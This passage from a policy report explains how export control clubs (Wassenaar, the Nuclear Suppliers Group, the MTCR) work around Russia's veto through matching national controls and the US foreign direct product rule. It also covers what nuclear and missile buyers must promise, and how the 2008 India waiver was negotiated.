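|---|---|---|---|
| CoCom (to 1994) | Yes | Yes | Nothing extra, since any member could already block the sale |
| Nuclear Suppliers Group | No | Yes | Consult before approving (dual-use items) |
| Missile Technology Control Regime | No | Yes | Consult before approving |
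| Australia Group | No | Yes | Consult before approving |
| Wassenaar Arrangement | No | Yes | Report the approval afterwards |

The no-undercut rule puts little burden on members and needs no central authority. It makes refusing a sale easier, because a government has less reason to fear that a rival will take the order at once. Members can also tell from the notices when a buyer is trying one country after another.

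A buyer can still get round the rule by changing the order until it no longer looks similar, using a company that no member has refused, or turning to a supplier outside the club. Because every member receives each notice, a government that distrusts one of them may hesitate to reveal much in it.

### Russia and the Wassenaar list

Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has used its vote to keep new items off the control lists of Wassenaar, the Nuclear Suppliers Group and the missile regime, according to Bromley and Maletta. The effect on Wassenaar has drawn the most attention because its dual-use list covers many of the technologies governments now most want to control. Proposals on quantum computers, advanced chipmaking and additive manufacturing (industrial 3D printing) have failed there.

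The European Commission, the EU's executive, also blames Russia. In the explanatory note to its *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... of 8.9.2025 amending Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025), it said the clubs had made few changes in 2024 because Russia's behaviour made agreement difficult. The clubs meet in private, so outsiders cannot check who objected to what. The accounts of Russian vetoes come mainly from Western governments and researchers, but these accounts agree with one another, and many of the failed proposals have since become law in the countries that supported them.

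The members can still agree on less contested changes. At their plenary in Vienna on 3 and 4 December 2025, they updated entries on lasers, cameras, seabed surveying equipment, parachutes and ceramic composites, according to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes* (2025). They also removed some temperature sensors and underwater lights that no longer had military significance. The chair's statement mentions no new entries for quantum computers or advanced chips. The next plenary is due in December 2026.

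Membership has stalled as well. Montenegro meets all the conditions for joining Wassenaar, but Russia has been obstructing new members for some time, according to a Montenegrin government document reported in The Geopost's *Russia prevents Montenegro from joining international agreement on arms export control* (2025). The plenary the following month reviewed pending applications, and the number of members stayed at 42.

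American and European officials discussed either excluding Russia or working around it at a meeting in January 2024, according to a Center for Strategic and International Studies analysis summarised in the trade journal WorldECR (2024). The analysis called the possible result "Wassenaar minus one". It also criticised the arrangement for holding only one plenary a year, a problem that would remain if Russia left.

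Wassenaar's founding document has no procedure for expelling a member, and Russia could block the others from adding one. The other 41 members could leave and form a new club, but India, Turkey and South Africa have not joined Western sanctions on Russia and might not follow. Those who left would also lose Russia's commitment to the existing list, though it is unclear what that commitment is now worth. Bromley and Maletta note that proposals for alternative clubs have gained little support and that the existing ones still function, which they see as evidence that the existing clubs do something the alternatives would not.

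Wassenaar has problems besides Russia. In March 2025 the US Commerce Department reportedly restricted staff travel to Wassenaar meetings and sharply reduced contact with foreign governments. The other members can work around Russia more easily if the United States, the most powerful member, still attends.

### Matching national controls

Governments that cannot change the common list can still adopt the same controls at home without Russia's consent. If most of the countries that make an item do so, a buyer has almost as few suppliers to choose from as if the club had acted, and the veto matters much less.

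The United States used this method in September 2024, when it introduced licence requirements for quantum computers, advanced chipmaking machines, a recent transistor technology and 3D printers for metal parts. Partner countries had reached broad technical agreement on these controls, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Implements Controls on Quantum Computing and Other Advanced Technologies* (2024). Reuters' *US implements new controls on advanced technology alongside international partners* (2024) reported that several partners, including the United Kingdom, had already acted.

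The rule gave other countries an incentive to adopt equivalent controls. A new licence exception, Implemented Export Controls, lets American exporters ship an item without a licence to countries that have equivalent controls on that item, as Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Issues New Advanced Tech Controls, Including for Quantum Chips* (2024) explained. BIS keeps a table of which countries qualify for which items. If a country controls quantum computers but not metal printers, American exporters can send it the computers without a licence but still need one for the printers.

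Only a small group of countries qualified for the license exception at first, the law firm Morgan Lewis noted in *US Expands Controls on Quantum, Semiconductor Tech to Secure Industry Leadership* (2024). BIS added Denmark, Finland and Japan for some items within two weeks, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Updates Eligiblity Table for New Advanced Tech License Exception* (2024). Any member of a supplier club can block an applicant, but the United States alone judges whether a country's controls are good enough for this exception.

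American law treats this as a temporary solution. If the relevant club does not yet control a technology, the Bureau of Industry and Security has to note that the United States will seek to add it to the club's list. If Russia keeps its veto, the temporary solution may last a long time.

EU countries took a similar course, but at first they acted separately. France, the Netherlands, Spain, Italy, Germany, Finland and Sweden each adopted a national list, according to Hogan Lovells' *EU updates dual-use control list*. An exporter could therefore face a control in one EU country but not in its neighbour, even though goods move freely between them. EU law partly addresses this by letting one country require licences for items on another's list. The Commission published a compilation of the lists in July 2026 to make this easier, according to Global Sanctions' *EU publishes compilation of national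 dual-use control lists* (2026).

The Commission had by then found a way to apply many of the blocked controls across the EU. Its power to update the common EU list depends on commitments that EU countries have accepted as members of the supplier clubs. These are normally changes a whole club has adopted. But in May 2025 the EU countries told the Commission that they had all accepted further commitments, "also as members of the Wassenaar Arrangement". The Commission treated these commitments as sufficient, although it acknowledged that Wassenaar had not yet added the items to its list. The law firm Covington, in *The EU's Strategic Use of Sanctions and Export Controls in 2026* (2026), presents this as a way round the impasse.

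The legal argument is somewhat strained. Cyprus, one of the 27 EU countries, does not belong to Wassenaar, and it is odd to call a control a commitment within the club when the club has failed to adopt it. But all 27 governments agreed to it, and the new list took effect in November 2025.

The Commission used the same method the next year. Its September 2026 update added more chipmaking equipment and some advanced computing chips, according to The Brussels Times' *EU tightens export controls on high-tech goods with military potential* (2026). The update took effect on 20 November, the software company AEB reported in *Check your material master* (2026). The Commission asked in its *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2026) to keep its power to amend the list for another five years.

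Governments can adopt matching controls faster than they can reach consensus, and each stays in charge of its own law. Matching controls work best when a few friendly countries make nearly all of an item, as with the most advanced chipmaking machines. If an important producer stays out, it can take the orders the others refuse. Adopting matching lists also does not by itself commit governments to tell each other which sales they have refused or to consult each other before a sale.

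Bromley and Maletta have a broader worry about controls that a few allies adopt among themselves. The clubs' lists apply to all destinations, and many countries outside the clubs use them as a reference. The allies' controls are easier to see as a weapon against a particular rival, and governments that see them that way have less reason to copy them. But the deadlocked club has also helped the states that acted without it. Its technical experts discussed the quantum, chip and printing proposals before national governments adopted them, which made it easier for those governments to write similar rules.

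### The foreign direct product rule

The United States can also control a foreign company's exports without waiting for that company's government to act. Under the foreign direct product rule, BIS can require an American licence for a foreign-made item if it was produced directly from certain American technology or software, or in a factory whose essential equipment was made using such technology. Different versions of the rule apply to different products, countries and buyers.

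Suppose a Chinese company designs an advanced AI chip and orders it from a factory in Taiwan. The chip never enters the United States, and no American company sells it. But the factory uses American machines and design software, as almost every advanced chip factory does. If the chip exceeds American performance limits, the factory needs a licence from BIS to send it to China. A company that ignores the rule risks fines or losing access to the American tools it depends on.

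BIS expanded the foreign direct product rule in 2020 to cut off Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Within months TSMC, the Taiwanese manufacturer of Huawei's most advanced chips, had stopped supplying it. BIS added versions of the rule for Russia in February 2022 and for advanced chips bound for China that October, then gave the chip version worldwide scope in January 2025. The rule can also apply to named buyers. According to Export Compliance Daily, BIS announced restrictions on 70 organisations in March 2025, including 42 in China and 19 in Pakistan, and also applied the rule to some of them.

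No other member of a club can veto the foreign direct product rule, and it reaches producers whose governments refuse to adopt matching controls. It can also give governments a reason to adopt controls of their own. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) exempted countries that had adopted similar controls on Russia, and in December 2024 it exempted Japan and the Netherlands, among others, from a new version covering chipmaking equipment. Companies in those countries were then regulated by their own governments instead of the United States. The coalition coordinating controls on Russia had grown to more than 38 countries by September 2024, according to BIS, though most of them had their own reasons to oppose the invasion.

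The rule works only as long as foreign manufacturers need American technology. Each time Washington uses it, those manufacturers, and especially their Chinese customers, have more reason to find replacements. The rule also lets Washington overrule allies' decisions about their own industries, which can make them less willing to help with enforcement. American officials need that help because they cannot easily inspect factories or shipments abroad.

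In 2026, members of the US Congress proposed the MATCH Act, a bill to work with allied governments on restricting their chipmaking equipment in line with American rules. Bromley and Maletta report that some American observers thought it would probably fail unless the United States returned to negotiating with those governments.

Other countries can copy the method if they control something that manufacturers need. In October 2025 China announced that foreign companies would need its permission to export certain goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, metals used in magnets and electronics. It suspended the rule the following month during a trade truce with the United States.

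## What recipients must accept and what members are spared

A country outside the supplier clubs must meet their conditions whenever it buys a listed item from a member. Outsiders often object that the clubs excuse their own members from these conditions, but the clubs' texts support only part of this complaint. The nuclear guidelines exempt five countries from nearly all their conditions. All five belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, but the other 43 members have to make the same promises as outsiders when they buy from another member. Most of the members' other advantages come from national laws, particularly American ones, and from the rules covering what a country sells but not what it builds for itself.

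### What a nuclear buyer must promise

The IAEA's *Communication received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Korea* (2016) reproduces the group's guidelines as they stood that year, including the conditions for trigger-list items. The buyer's government must make the promises, whoever placed the order. It must formally rule out using the items in any nuclear explosive device, including for a "peaceful" explosion like India's in 1974. It must also protect nuclear material and plants against unauthorised use, to a standard agreed with the supplier. Small amounts of material are exempt, so a supplier can send a country just under 500 kg of natural uranium in a calendar year without applying the guidelines.

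The most demanding condition is that the buyer must already have a full-scope safeguards agreement in force with the IAEA. Suppose a country wants to import a research reactor and already has a plutonium laboratory that it built alone. The 1978 guidelines required it to open only the imported reactor and its fuel to inspectors. Under the present rule, it must also open the laboratory before it can import the reactor.

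The members adopted this rule in Warsaw in 1992, seventeen years after France had refused it. The group's own account, in the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Republic of Kazakhstan* (2019), traces the rule to a committee recommendation at the Non-Proliferation Treaty's 1990 review conference. The treaty's parties endorsed the rule in 1995, and since most of them did not belong to the group, many outsiders have accepted it in principle.

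The rule adds no obligation for most buyers, because non-nuclear-weapon states that join the treaty have to accept full-scope safeguards anyway. It mainly affects India, Israel and Pakistan, which have nuclear programmes and never joined. Suppliers can still send such countries items essential to the safe operation of existing safeguarded plants, and can complete contracts that predate the rule.

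Under the guidelines, a buyer that ends its full-scope agreement, for example by leaving the treaty, must accept a narrower one covering the items it imported and anything it made with them. If the IAEA can no longer inspect at all, the supplier and the buyer are supposed to work out their own checks. A buyer that refuses those checks has promised to let the supplier take the items back. A government that has just expelled inspectors is unlikely to hand over a reactor, so this promise probably matters more as a legal claim than as a remedy.

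If the buyer wants to pass an item on, the next recipient must give the same assurances, and in some cases the original supplier must also consent. Consent is always required for heavy water, weapons-usable material, and plants for enrichment, reprocessing or heavy-water production. For an ordinary reactor part, it is required only if the country passing the part on does not demand full-scope safeguards from its own customers. A country can therefore avoid needing consent for such parts by adopting the club's main rule, even if it never joins.

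A buyer that breaks its promises may lose its supplies. If the IAEA's board finds that a country has violated its safeguards agreement, members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group should meet within a month to compare their policies and agree on a response. Each government still decides for itself whether to stop its exports.

The conditions for dual-use items are lighter. Under the IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Kazakhstan* (2019), the buyer must state where and how it will use the item and promise not to use it in a nuclear explosive programme or in nuclear plants outside safeguards. The promise also covers any replica, since a skilled workshop could copy an imported machine. Officials should consider whether the buyer's country has full-scope safeguards, but the guidelines do not require them. A Pakistani factory with a convincing civilian purpose could therefore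 buy a listed machine tool, although Pakistan's government could not buy a reactor.

### Enrichment and reprocessing after 2011

An enrichment plant that makes reactor fuel can also make uranium for a bomb, and a reprocessing plant separates plutonium, which can be used in one too. Even full-scope safeguards give limited protection, because a country could build up stocks of either material legally and then expel the inspectors. For decades the guidelines said only that suppliers should "exercise restraint" in selling these plants, which left each government to decide what restraint meant. That wording was still in the 2003 version (IAEA, 2003).

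In 2011 the members agreed on specific criteria. A non-nuclear-weapon state that wants an enrichment or reprocessing plant, or the equipment or technology for one, must now meet at least the following:

- It belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and fully complies with it.
- It has no serious safeguards breach under consideration by the IAEA's board, and no outstanding demands from the board to restore confidence in its programme.
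- It follows the Nuclear Suppliers Group's guidelines and has reported to the UN Security Council that it has effective export controls.
- It has an agreement with the supplier's government on non-explosive use, permanent safeguards and retransfer.
- It has promised the supplier to protect the plant to an agreed standard.
- It has committed itself to IAEA safety standards and follows the accepted safety conventions.

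The third criterion requires a buyer outside the group to follow rules it had no vote on. A buyer that meets all six criteria still has no right to a plant, because each supplier can weigh any other factor it considers relevant.

The buyer must also accept an Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives IAEA inspectors more information and wider access than ordinary safeguards do. Until it does, a regional system for accounting for nuclear material can serve instead if the IAEA's board has approved it. The guidelines name no country, but this alternative suits Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other's nuclear sites through a joint agency and had not accepted the protocol by 2011. As members, either could have blocked the new criteria, while a non-member with the same objection to the protocol could not.

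Further limits apply to enrichment. The supplier should seek a binding promise that the plant will never enrich uranium above 20 per cent, far below the level weapons designers prefer. If the technology was already working on a significant scale by the end of 2008, the supplier should also avoid handing over the know-how to design and make the equipment. The buyer then gets a plant it can run but cannot copy, an arrangement people in the industry call a "black box".

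Partners in a joint enrichment business can share this know-how among themselves if they all agree. Urenco, which Britain, Germany and the Netherlands set up in the 1970s, is the obvious example. This provision protects countries that already have the technology but does much less for the many members without an enrichment industry, which would get the same sealed plant as an outsider. Under the guidelines, these arrangements must also respect Article IV of the treaty, on peaceful nuclear energy, and may not cancel the rights of countries that meet the criteria.

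### Assurances for missile items

If an item could contribute to a delivery system for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the MTCR guidelines require the buyer's government to promise that the buyer will use the item only for the stated purpose. It must also promise that the buyer will get the supplier's consent before modifying or copying the item, or passing on the item, a copy or anything derived from it. When a member sells a Category I item, which is rare, these promises must be binding undertakings between governments. The exporting government must also take responsibility for ensuring that the buyer keeps to the stated use.

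According to an older guidance page from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the State Department obtained a "Missile Technology Assurance" from the buyer's government, which could take more than 30 days. Without one, officials would generally refuse the American exporter a licence.

No international agency checks these promises. IAEA inspectors can count the fuel in an imported reactor, but nobody has a standing right to see what became of an imported guidance system. A supplier that wants to check has to negotiate its own access or rely on intelligence. A missile buyer therefore gives up less than a nuclear buyer, and the supplier gets less assurance. This may be one reason the missile regime relies so heavily on refusing the most dangerous sales.

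### The exemption for nuclear-weapon states

The first paragraph of the nuclear guidelines limits them to transfers to non-nuclear-weapon states, except for the controls on retransfer, which apply to sales to every country. A supplier can therefore sell a reactor to the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France or China without asking for the promises on explosives, physical protection or safeguards. China, for example, has bought power reactors from France, Russia and the United States while keeping its weapons plants closed to inspectors.

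This exemption follows the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which requires safeguards only in non-nuclear-weapon states. It also has some practical logic, because safeguards are meant to detect a country secretly turning civil material into weapons, and these five countries already have weapons openly. All five have voluntarily opened some civil sites to the IAEA, though they choose which sites to offer. But a nuclear-weapon state that imports fuel and equipment for its power stations can keep more of its own uranium and engineers for its weapons programme.

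The dual-use guidelines contain a similar but less consistent exemption. Their basic principle tells suppliers not to approve a transfer "for use in a non-nuclear-weapon state in a nuclear explosive activity". A German company could sell a machine tool to a British warhead factory without violating that principle, which should have eased the British Ministry of Defence's fear that the rules would obstruct its purchases. But the guidelines also tell suppliers to obtain a promise against use in *any* nuclear explosive activity, with no exception for the five recognised nuclear-weapon states. If a supplier took this requirement literally, the British factory could not honestly sign. To make the sale, the supplier would have to treat the promise as a way to uphold the basic principle, and so as unnecessary when the buyer is a recognised nuclear-weapon state.

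The Nuclear Suppliers Group rejects the idea that its members have excused themselves. In the account published by the IAEA, it points out that most members lack a self-sufficient fuel cycle and are major importers of nuclear items, so they have to give the same assurances as countries outside the group. The membership figures support this, since 43 of the 48 members are non-nuclear-weapon states that are parties to the treaty. Germany and Japan have never had the exemption, although they attended the group's first meeting. The exemption depends on having tested a bomb before 1967, not on membership, so France would keep it if it left the group.

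The objection is stronger when it concerns who made the rules. Any of the five nuclear-weapon states can veto a change to the guidelines, including one that would extend full-scope safeguards to them. The group's non-nuclear-weapon states also have a veto, but they cannot use it to remove an existing exemption.

### Controlling sales but not possession

The clubs' guidelines apply to exports. The MTCR guidelines cover transfers "to any destination beyond the Government's jurisdiction or control", so a member may design, build and deploy at home the same missile that it refuses to sell. The United States, Russia, France and the United Kingdom all have nuclear missiles far above the Category I threshold. India has continued to develop its own ballistic missiles since joining in 2016. Similarly, under the American chip rules, American companies can fill data centres at home with chips that they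 need a licence to export.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty partly closes this gap for nuclear weapons. Under Article II, the 43 non-nuclear-weapon states in the Nuclear Suppliers Group have promised not to make or acquire the weapons that their export rules are meant to prevent. No such treaty exists for missiles. Members of the Missile Technology Control Regime led the creation of the Hague Code of Conduct of November 2002. According to the Arms Control Association, the code calls on all countries to restrain their own development of ballistic missiles that can carry weapons of mass destruction and to reduce their arsenals. The code shows that members recognised the gap, but it is voluntary and gives no one outside the regime a way to hold them to the same standard.

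The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation suggests that a new member can help legitimise its existing long-range missiles in the eyes of other members by showing that it handles the technology responsibly, and that this may have influenced India's decision to join. India's motives are hard to verify, but the incentive is real, since a government that promises not to export missiles loses some sales but can keep all of its own missiles.

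The missile guidelines also leave out manned aircraft. Many combat aircraft can carry more than 500 kg further than 300 km, and several can deliver nuclear bombs. There are reasons to treat them differently, since air forces use them for many other purposes and air defences can stop them more easily than ballistic missiles. But the exclusion also spared an important export industry in several founding members.

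The Missile Technology Control Regime (MTCR) does not formally exempt trade among its own members. It states that its guidelines "do not distinguish between exports to Partners and exports to non-Partners". The presumption of denial applies to a Category I sale from France to Italy as well as to one from France to Egypt, and so does the ban on exporting factories that make Category I systems. Membership gives no right to buy technology from other members. The MTCR says elsewhere that members have also agreed to obtain promises that buyers will seek their consent before sending items on to a third country.

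The rules therefore favor members that already make large rockets. A member without a rocket industry cannot import a complete Category I factory from any country that follows the guidelines. Like a country outside the regime, it can still build one, but it must develop much of the technology itself or buy parts case by case.

### Club membership in American licensing

National export laws often treat members better than the clubs' guidelines require. In the US, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* sorts countries into groups, four of which are based on the clubs. Group A:1 is for Wassenaar, A:2 for the missile regime, A:3 for the Australia Group and A:4 for the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

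The benefit is clearest for nuclear dual-use items. For much of this list, the Bureau of Industry and Security requires a licence to every destination except the countries in A:4. An American company can therefore ship a listed high-frequency inverter to Brazil without a nuclear licence but needs one to ship it to Chile. Both countries belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and have full-scope safeguards, but only Brazil is a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

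The dual-use guidelines do not require this difference. Under them, suppliers should obtain a statement of use and a promise from the buyer whether or not the buyer's country is a member. However, a supplier needs a promise about retransfer only from countries that do not follow the guidelines. This gives adherents outside the group a small privilege, although the group tells them that adherence brings "no rights or privileges". EU governments have also reserved the right to apply the rules to trade with one another in the light of their commitments to the Union. All 27 belong to the group, so this reservation covers trade among more than half its members.

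Countries that join do not always get the American benefit immediately. Latvia entered the Nuclear Suppliers Group in October 1997, but the United States did not remove its licence requirement for nuclear dual-use items until 2001. The Federal Register rule that removed it also added Latvia and Ukraine to the table of favoured countries.

Membership in a supplier club does not guarantee easier access to American goods either. The United States leaves China, Russia and Belarus out of A:4, although all three belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. It also leaves Russia out of the missile group, and Malta, Russia and Ukraine out of the Wassenaar group. American officials removed Belarus from A:4 after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and placed it in two groups of countries that raise nuclear and missile concerns, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Frequently Asked Questions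 Country Group and Country Chart Changes* (2022). Belarus lost its easier access even though it kept its seat and veto in the Nuclear Suppliers Group.

India received a benefit more than four years before the missile regime admitted it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 1 to Part 740* (2011) already marked it in the regime's column. In the Federal Register's *Revisions to U.S. Export and Reexport Controls*, officials explained that they were taking India out of three country groups and adding it to another, citing its non-proliferation record, its commitment to multilateral export standards and its strategic partnership with the United States.

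Club membership matters much less for missile items. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Missile technology* rule requires a licence to every country except Australia, Canada and the United Kingdom. France, Germany, Italy and Japan helped found the regime, yet American exporters still need licences to send them listed missile parts. Another of the bureau's rules requires licences even for unlisted goods if the exporter knows they are for certain nuclear uses, and it exempts a separate list of named countries. American officials evidently start with club membership when deciding whom to trust, then depart from it when their own view of a country differs.

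These preferences still give governments a practical reason to join a club and improve their export controls. They also make it harder to describe the clubs as purely technical bodies, since the same sale to two countries with the same safeguards can require different paperwork if only one of them is a member.

### Sanctions that spare members

A 1990 statute, which appears in the U.S. Code under *Transfers of missile equipment or technology by foreign persons*, requires the President to penalise foreign companies that knowingly trade in listed missile items if the trade contributes to missiles in a country that is not an "MTCR adherent". This term covers full members and countries that apply the regime's standards under an understanding with the United States. "Missiles" means Category I systems and others of similar capability.

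A company that sells Category II items in this way loses its US government contracts for missile technology and its access to licences for American missile equipment for two years. For Category I items, it loses all US government contracts and any licence for American munitions for at least two years. If the sale substantially helped a missile programme, the President must also ban imports of the company's products for at least two years. The President can waive the penalties after deciding that a waiver is essential to national security and notifying Congress.

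The statute exempts most sales that an adherent's government has lawfully authorised, and sales to end users in an adherent country. If an Italian company and a Chinese company each sell rocket-motor casings to Pakistan's missile programme with their own government's permission, only the Chinese company faces sanctions, because Italy belongs to the missile regime and China does not. The Italian company would lose its exemption if it had obtained its licence by fraud. If both sold the casings to India instead, neither would face sanctions under this statute, even if India used them in a long-range ballistic missile.

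Adherents' companies also get some protection from US sanctions when they sell without permission. If their own government prosecutes them, or investigates and finds them innocent, the President must withhold or lift the sanctions, provided the United States is satisfied with how that government handled the case.

The argument for these exemptions is reasonable. The United States wants other governments to control missile exports, and punishing companies for sales that those governments had examined and approved would undermine that effort. But the exemptions depend on members judging such sales carefully, which the missile regime has no way to verify. The exemptions also cover sales to members' own missile programmes, which have nothing to do with how carefully those members control exports.

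Congress later had doubts about how widely the exemption should apply. In 1994 it required the President to report on and explain any American action that led to a country becoming an adherent. In 1999 it added a report from the Director of Central Intelligence on any credible evidence that the country had made sanctionable sales in the previous two years. The 1999 law also removed some government-controlled exporters from the exemption and set stricter terms for countries outside the regime that reach an understanding with Washington after the start of 2000. To count as an adherent, such a country must either promise not to supply missile programmes in non-adherent countries or accept that the United States can still sanction its exporters. Full members qualify without making either commitment to Washington, so joining the regime now protects a country's exporters more than following its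 rules from outside.

### One steam generator and three buyers

To compare the rules, suppose a Japanese company has orders for identical steam generators from France, Brazil and Pakistan. A steam generator is a large heat exchanger in which water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water, making steam to drive the turbine. The trigger list covers steam generators specially designed for a reactor's cooling circuit, but not the heat exchangers in the emergency cooling system.

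France is a nuclear-weapon state, so the guidelines do not require Japan to ask it for safeguards or for a promise not to use the generator for nuclear explosives. If France later sold the generator to a non-nuclear-weapon state, it would have to obtain the usual assurances from that buyer. It would not need Japan's consent, because France requires full-scope safeguards from such buyers.

Brazil has belonged to the Nuclear Suppliers Group since 1996, but its membership changes almost nothing about this purchase. Its government must still promise not to use the generator in a nuclear explosive, and it must protect its nuclear plants and material and keep all its nuclear material under safeguards. Brazil already has the necessary safeguards agreement, so Japan can approve the sale. Like France, Brazil could resell the generator without Japan's consent, but only because it requires full-scope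 safeguards from its own customers.

Pakistan has nuclear weapons, as France does, but it counts as a non-nuclear-weapon state because it did not test one until 1998. It keeps part of its nuclear programme outside safeguards, so Japan should refuse Pakistan's orders for nuclear equipment. Japan could make an exception if, for example, a generator at one of Pakistan's safeguarded power stations was failing and the station could not run safely without a replacement. To buy freely, Pakistan would have to accept full-scope safeguards, which would in effect mean giving up its weapons.

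An American manufacturer would have to impose some extra conditions. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's export rules include a general licence for some reactor components, which lets exporters ship to approved destinations without applying each time, and they list embargoed and restricted destinations separately. When a company does have to apply for a licence to export nuclear equipment, US federal regulations require a guarantee against explosive use and American consent to any retransfer. Neither condition exempts nuclear-weapon states, so France would have to accept conditions that the guidelines spare it. It would still avoid safeguards, because the American rule requires only those required by the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

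The table adds two other American exports, a nuclear dual-use item and a missile part, for which club membership matters in different ways.

| | France | Brazil | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is it a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty? | Yes | No | No |
| Does it belong to the Nuclear Suppliers Group? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Do the guidelines require a promise of no explosive use? | No | Yes | Yes |
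| Do they require full-scope safeguards? | No | Yes, and it has them | Yes, and it lacks them |
| Can it buy a new steam generator from a member? | Yes | Yes | Only in rare cases, such as plant safety |
| Does a US exporter need a nuclear licence for a listed dual-use item such as an inverter? | No | No | Yes |
| Does a US exporter need a licence for a listed missile part? | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Brazil's membership in the Nuclear Suppliers Group helps it buy only the inverter. Its safeguards matter far more for buying the steam generator, and a country outside the group, such as Chile, could buy one on the same terms. India would be in much the same position as Pakistan without the waiver that members granted it in 2008.

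## Making exceptions for favoured outsiders

Supplier clubs have spared favoured countries from standing rules in three ways. The first is a waiver, in which all the members agree that a rule will not apply to a named state. India received one in 2008, when the members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group agreed to let it buy reactors and fuel, although the group's guidelines still require full-scope safeguards and India still does not accept them. The second is grandfathering, in which an exporter relies on a deal it made before the rule applied to it, as China claimed to do when it sold reactors to Pakistan. The third is reinterpretation, in which a government reads the existing text more loosely, as the United States did with the missile guidelines to sell large drones. Neither China nor the United States obtained the other members' consent.

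### What India promised

India and the United States announced their bargain in July 2005. According to Bush and Singh (2005), in *Joint Statement by President George W. Bush and Prime Minister Manmohan Singh*, the president would ask Congress to change American law and would work with allies "to adjust international regimes". He reasoned that India, as a responsible state with advanced nuclear technology, should have "the same benefits and advantages as other such states". In return, Singh said that India would:

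- separate its civilian nuclear plants from its military ones and put the civilian plants under IAEA safeguards;
- sign an Additional Protocol covering the civilian plants;
- continue its moratorium on nuclear tests;
- work towards a treaty to end the production of plutonium and enriched uranium for weapons;
- keep enrichment and reprocessing technology from states that did not have it;
- bring its export controls into line with the nuclear and missile guidelines.

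The test moratorium was already Indian policy. The main concession was the separation plan, and India itself decided which plants counted as civilian. In March 2006 it offered to put at least eight more power reactors under safeguards by 2014, according to Kimball (2008).

Neither government claimed that the bargain would limit India's weapons. According to the Arms Control Association, Singh told his parliament that nothing in the statement amounted to "limiting or inhibiting our strategic nuclear weapons program". Nicholas Burns, a senior State Department official, insisted that the United States was not recognising India as a nuclear-weapon state.

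Congress changed the law in December 2006 with the Hyde Act, which requires American nuclear trade to stop if India tests a weapon, unless the president intervenes. The two governments finished a bilateral trade agreement in July 2007. The IAEA's board approved India's safeguards agreement on 1 August 2008, which left the Nuclear Suppliers Group as the main obstacle.

### How the members reached consensus

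The members discussed an American draft in Vienna in late August but did not reach agreement. Phil Goff, New Zealand's disarmament minister, called the talks "robust and constructive" in Scoop's *US-India civil nuclear agreement* (2008).

Austria, Ireland, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway and Switzerland led the resistance to the waiver, according to the Arms Control Association's *NSG, Congress Approve Nuclear Trade with India*. They wanted the waiver to end trade if India held another nuclear test and to prohibit sales of enrichment and reprocessing technology. India wanted no conditions. Its external affairs minister, Pranab Mukherjee, said it could not accept "prescriptive conditionalities", according to an Indian newspaper quoted by the Arms Control Association.

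India had no seat when the members met again on 4 September, but it helped to write its own exception. Small committees drafted wording, which the Americans passed to Indian officials to accept, change or reject, according to a senior Indian official cited in *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008).

On 5 September Mukherjee reaffirmed India's test moratorium and its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. The *Statement by External Affairs Minister of India on the Civil Nuclear Initiative* (Ministry of External Affairs, India, 2008) also called India's commitment to eliminating nuclear weapons "long-standing and steadfast". One European diplomat described the circulation of this text as the turning point. Ireland and several others replied that a declaration was no substitute for an explicit condition.

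Accounts of the last night differ. Varadarajan's Indian source said that China, which had asked for time to consult Beijing, gave way first and New Zealand last. According to Pacific Forum (2019), New Zealand had already accepted the text by the end of the second day, and only Austria and Ireland still held out, reportedly with Chinese encouragement. Both accounts describe a shrinking group of holdouts under heavy American pressure. Secretary of State Condoleezza Rice lobbied governments by telephone, and a European diplomat told Varadarajan that several countries had been "leaned on at the highest levels". Decisions required consensus, so any of the holdouts could have blocked the text, but none wanted to do so alone.

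### What the waiver allows

The members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group adopted the waiver on 6 September. The group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) lists India's commitments and then sets aside the full-scope rule with the words "Notwithstanding paragraphs 4(a), 4 (b) and 4 (c)". Members may now sell India trigger-list items "for use in IAEA safeguarded civil nuclear facilities", and a parallel clause covers dual-use items. All the other conditions still apply. In effect, the waiver returned India to the pre-1992 rule, which required safeguards only on imported items.

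The countries that had resisted got a clause saying that the policy was "based on the commitments and actions" India had described, and a duty to meet if any member thought circumstances required it. Trade would not end automatically after a test. The clause on India's commitments also says that the policy is "without prejudice to national positions". Varadarajan traced this phrase to Argentina and Brazil, which did not want to endorse limits on enrichment technology as a non-proliferation measure. Indian officials thought the phrase also weakened the link between their promises and the waiver.

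Several governments therefore stated publicly how they interpreted the waiver. New Zealand said it expected the waiver to become "null and void" after an Indian test, and Japan said that ending trade would be the logical consequence. But the group would need a new consensus to withdraw the waiver, so one member friendly to India could keep it in force. Each supplier would then have to decide for itself whether to stop selling. Arms Control Wonk (2008), a specialist blog, warned that India believed it had secured ways to soften the effects of another test, while members believed they could isolate the country again if it tested. India has not tested since 1998, so it is still unclear who was right.

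The resisting countries did better on enrichment and reprocessing. The waiver only repeated the existing call for restraint, but members gave private assurances that none of them intended to sell India this technology. In Washington, Howard Berman, who chaired the House foreign affairs committee, agreed to a quick vote on the bilateral agreement after Rice promised to give "highest priority" to a ban on such sales to states outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In 2011, three years after granting the exception, the group narrowed it by adopting general criteria that require a buyer to belong to the treaty, which rules out India.

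### The arguments over India

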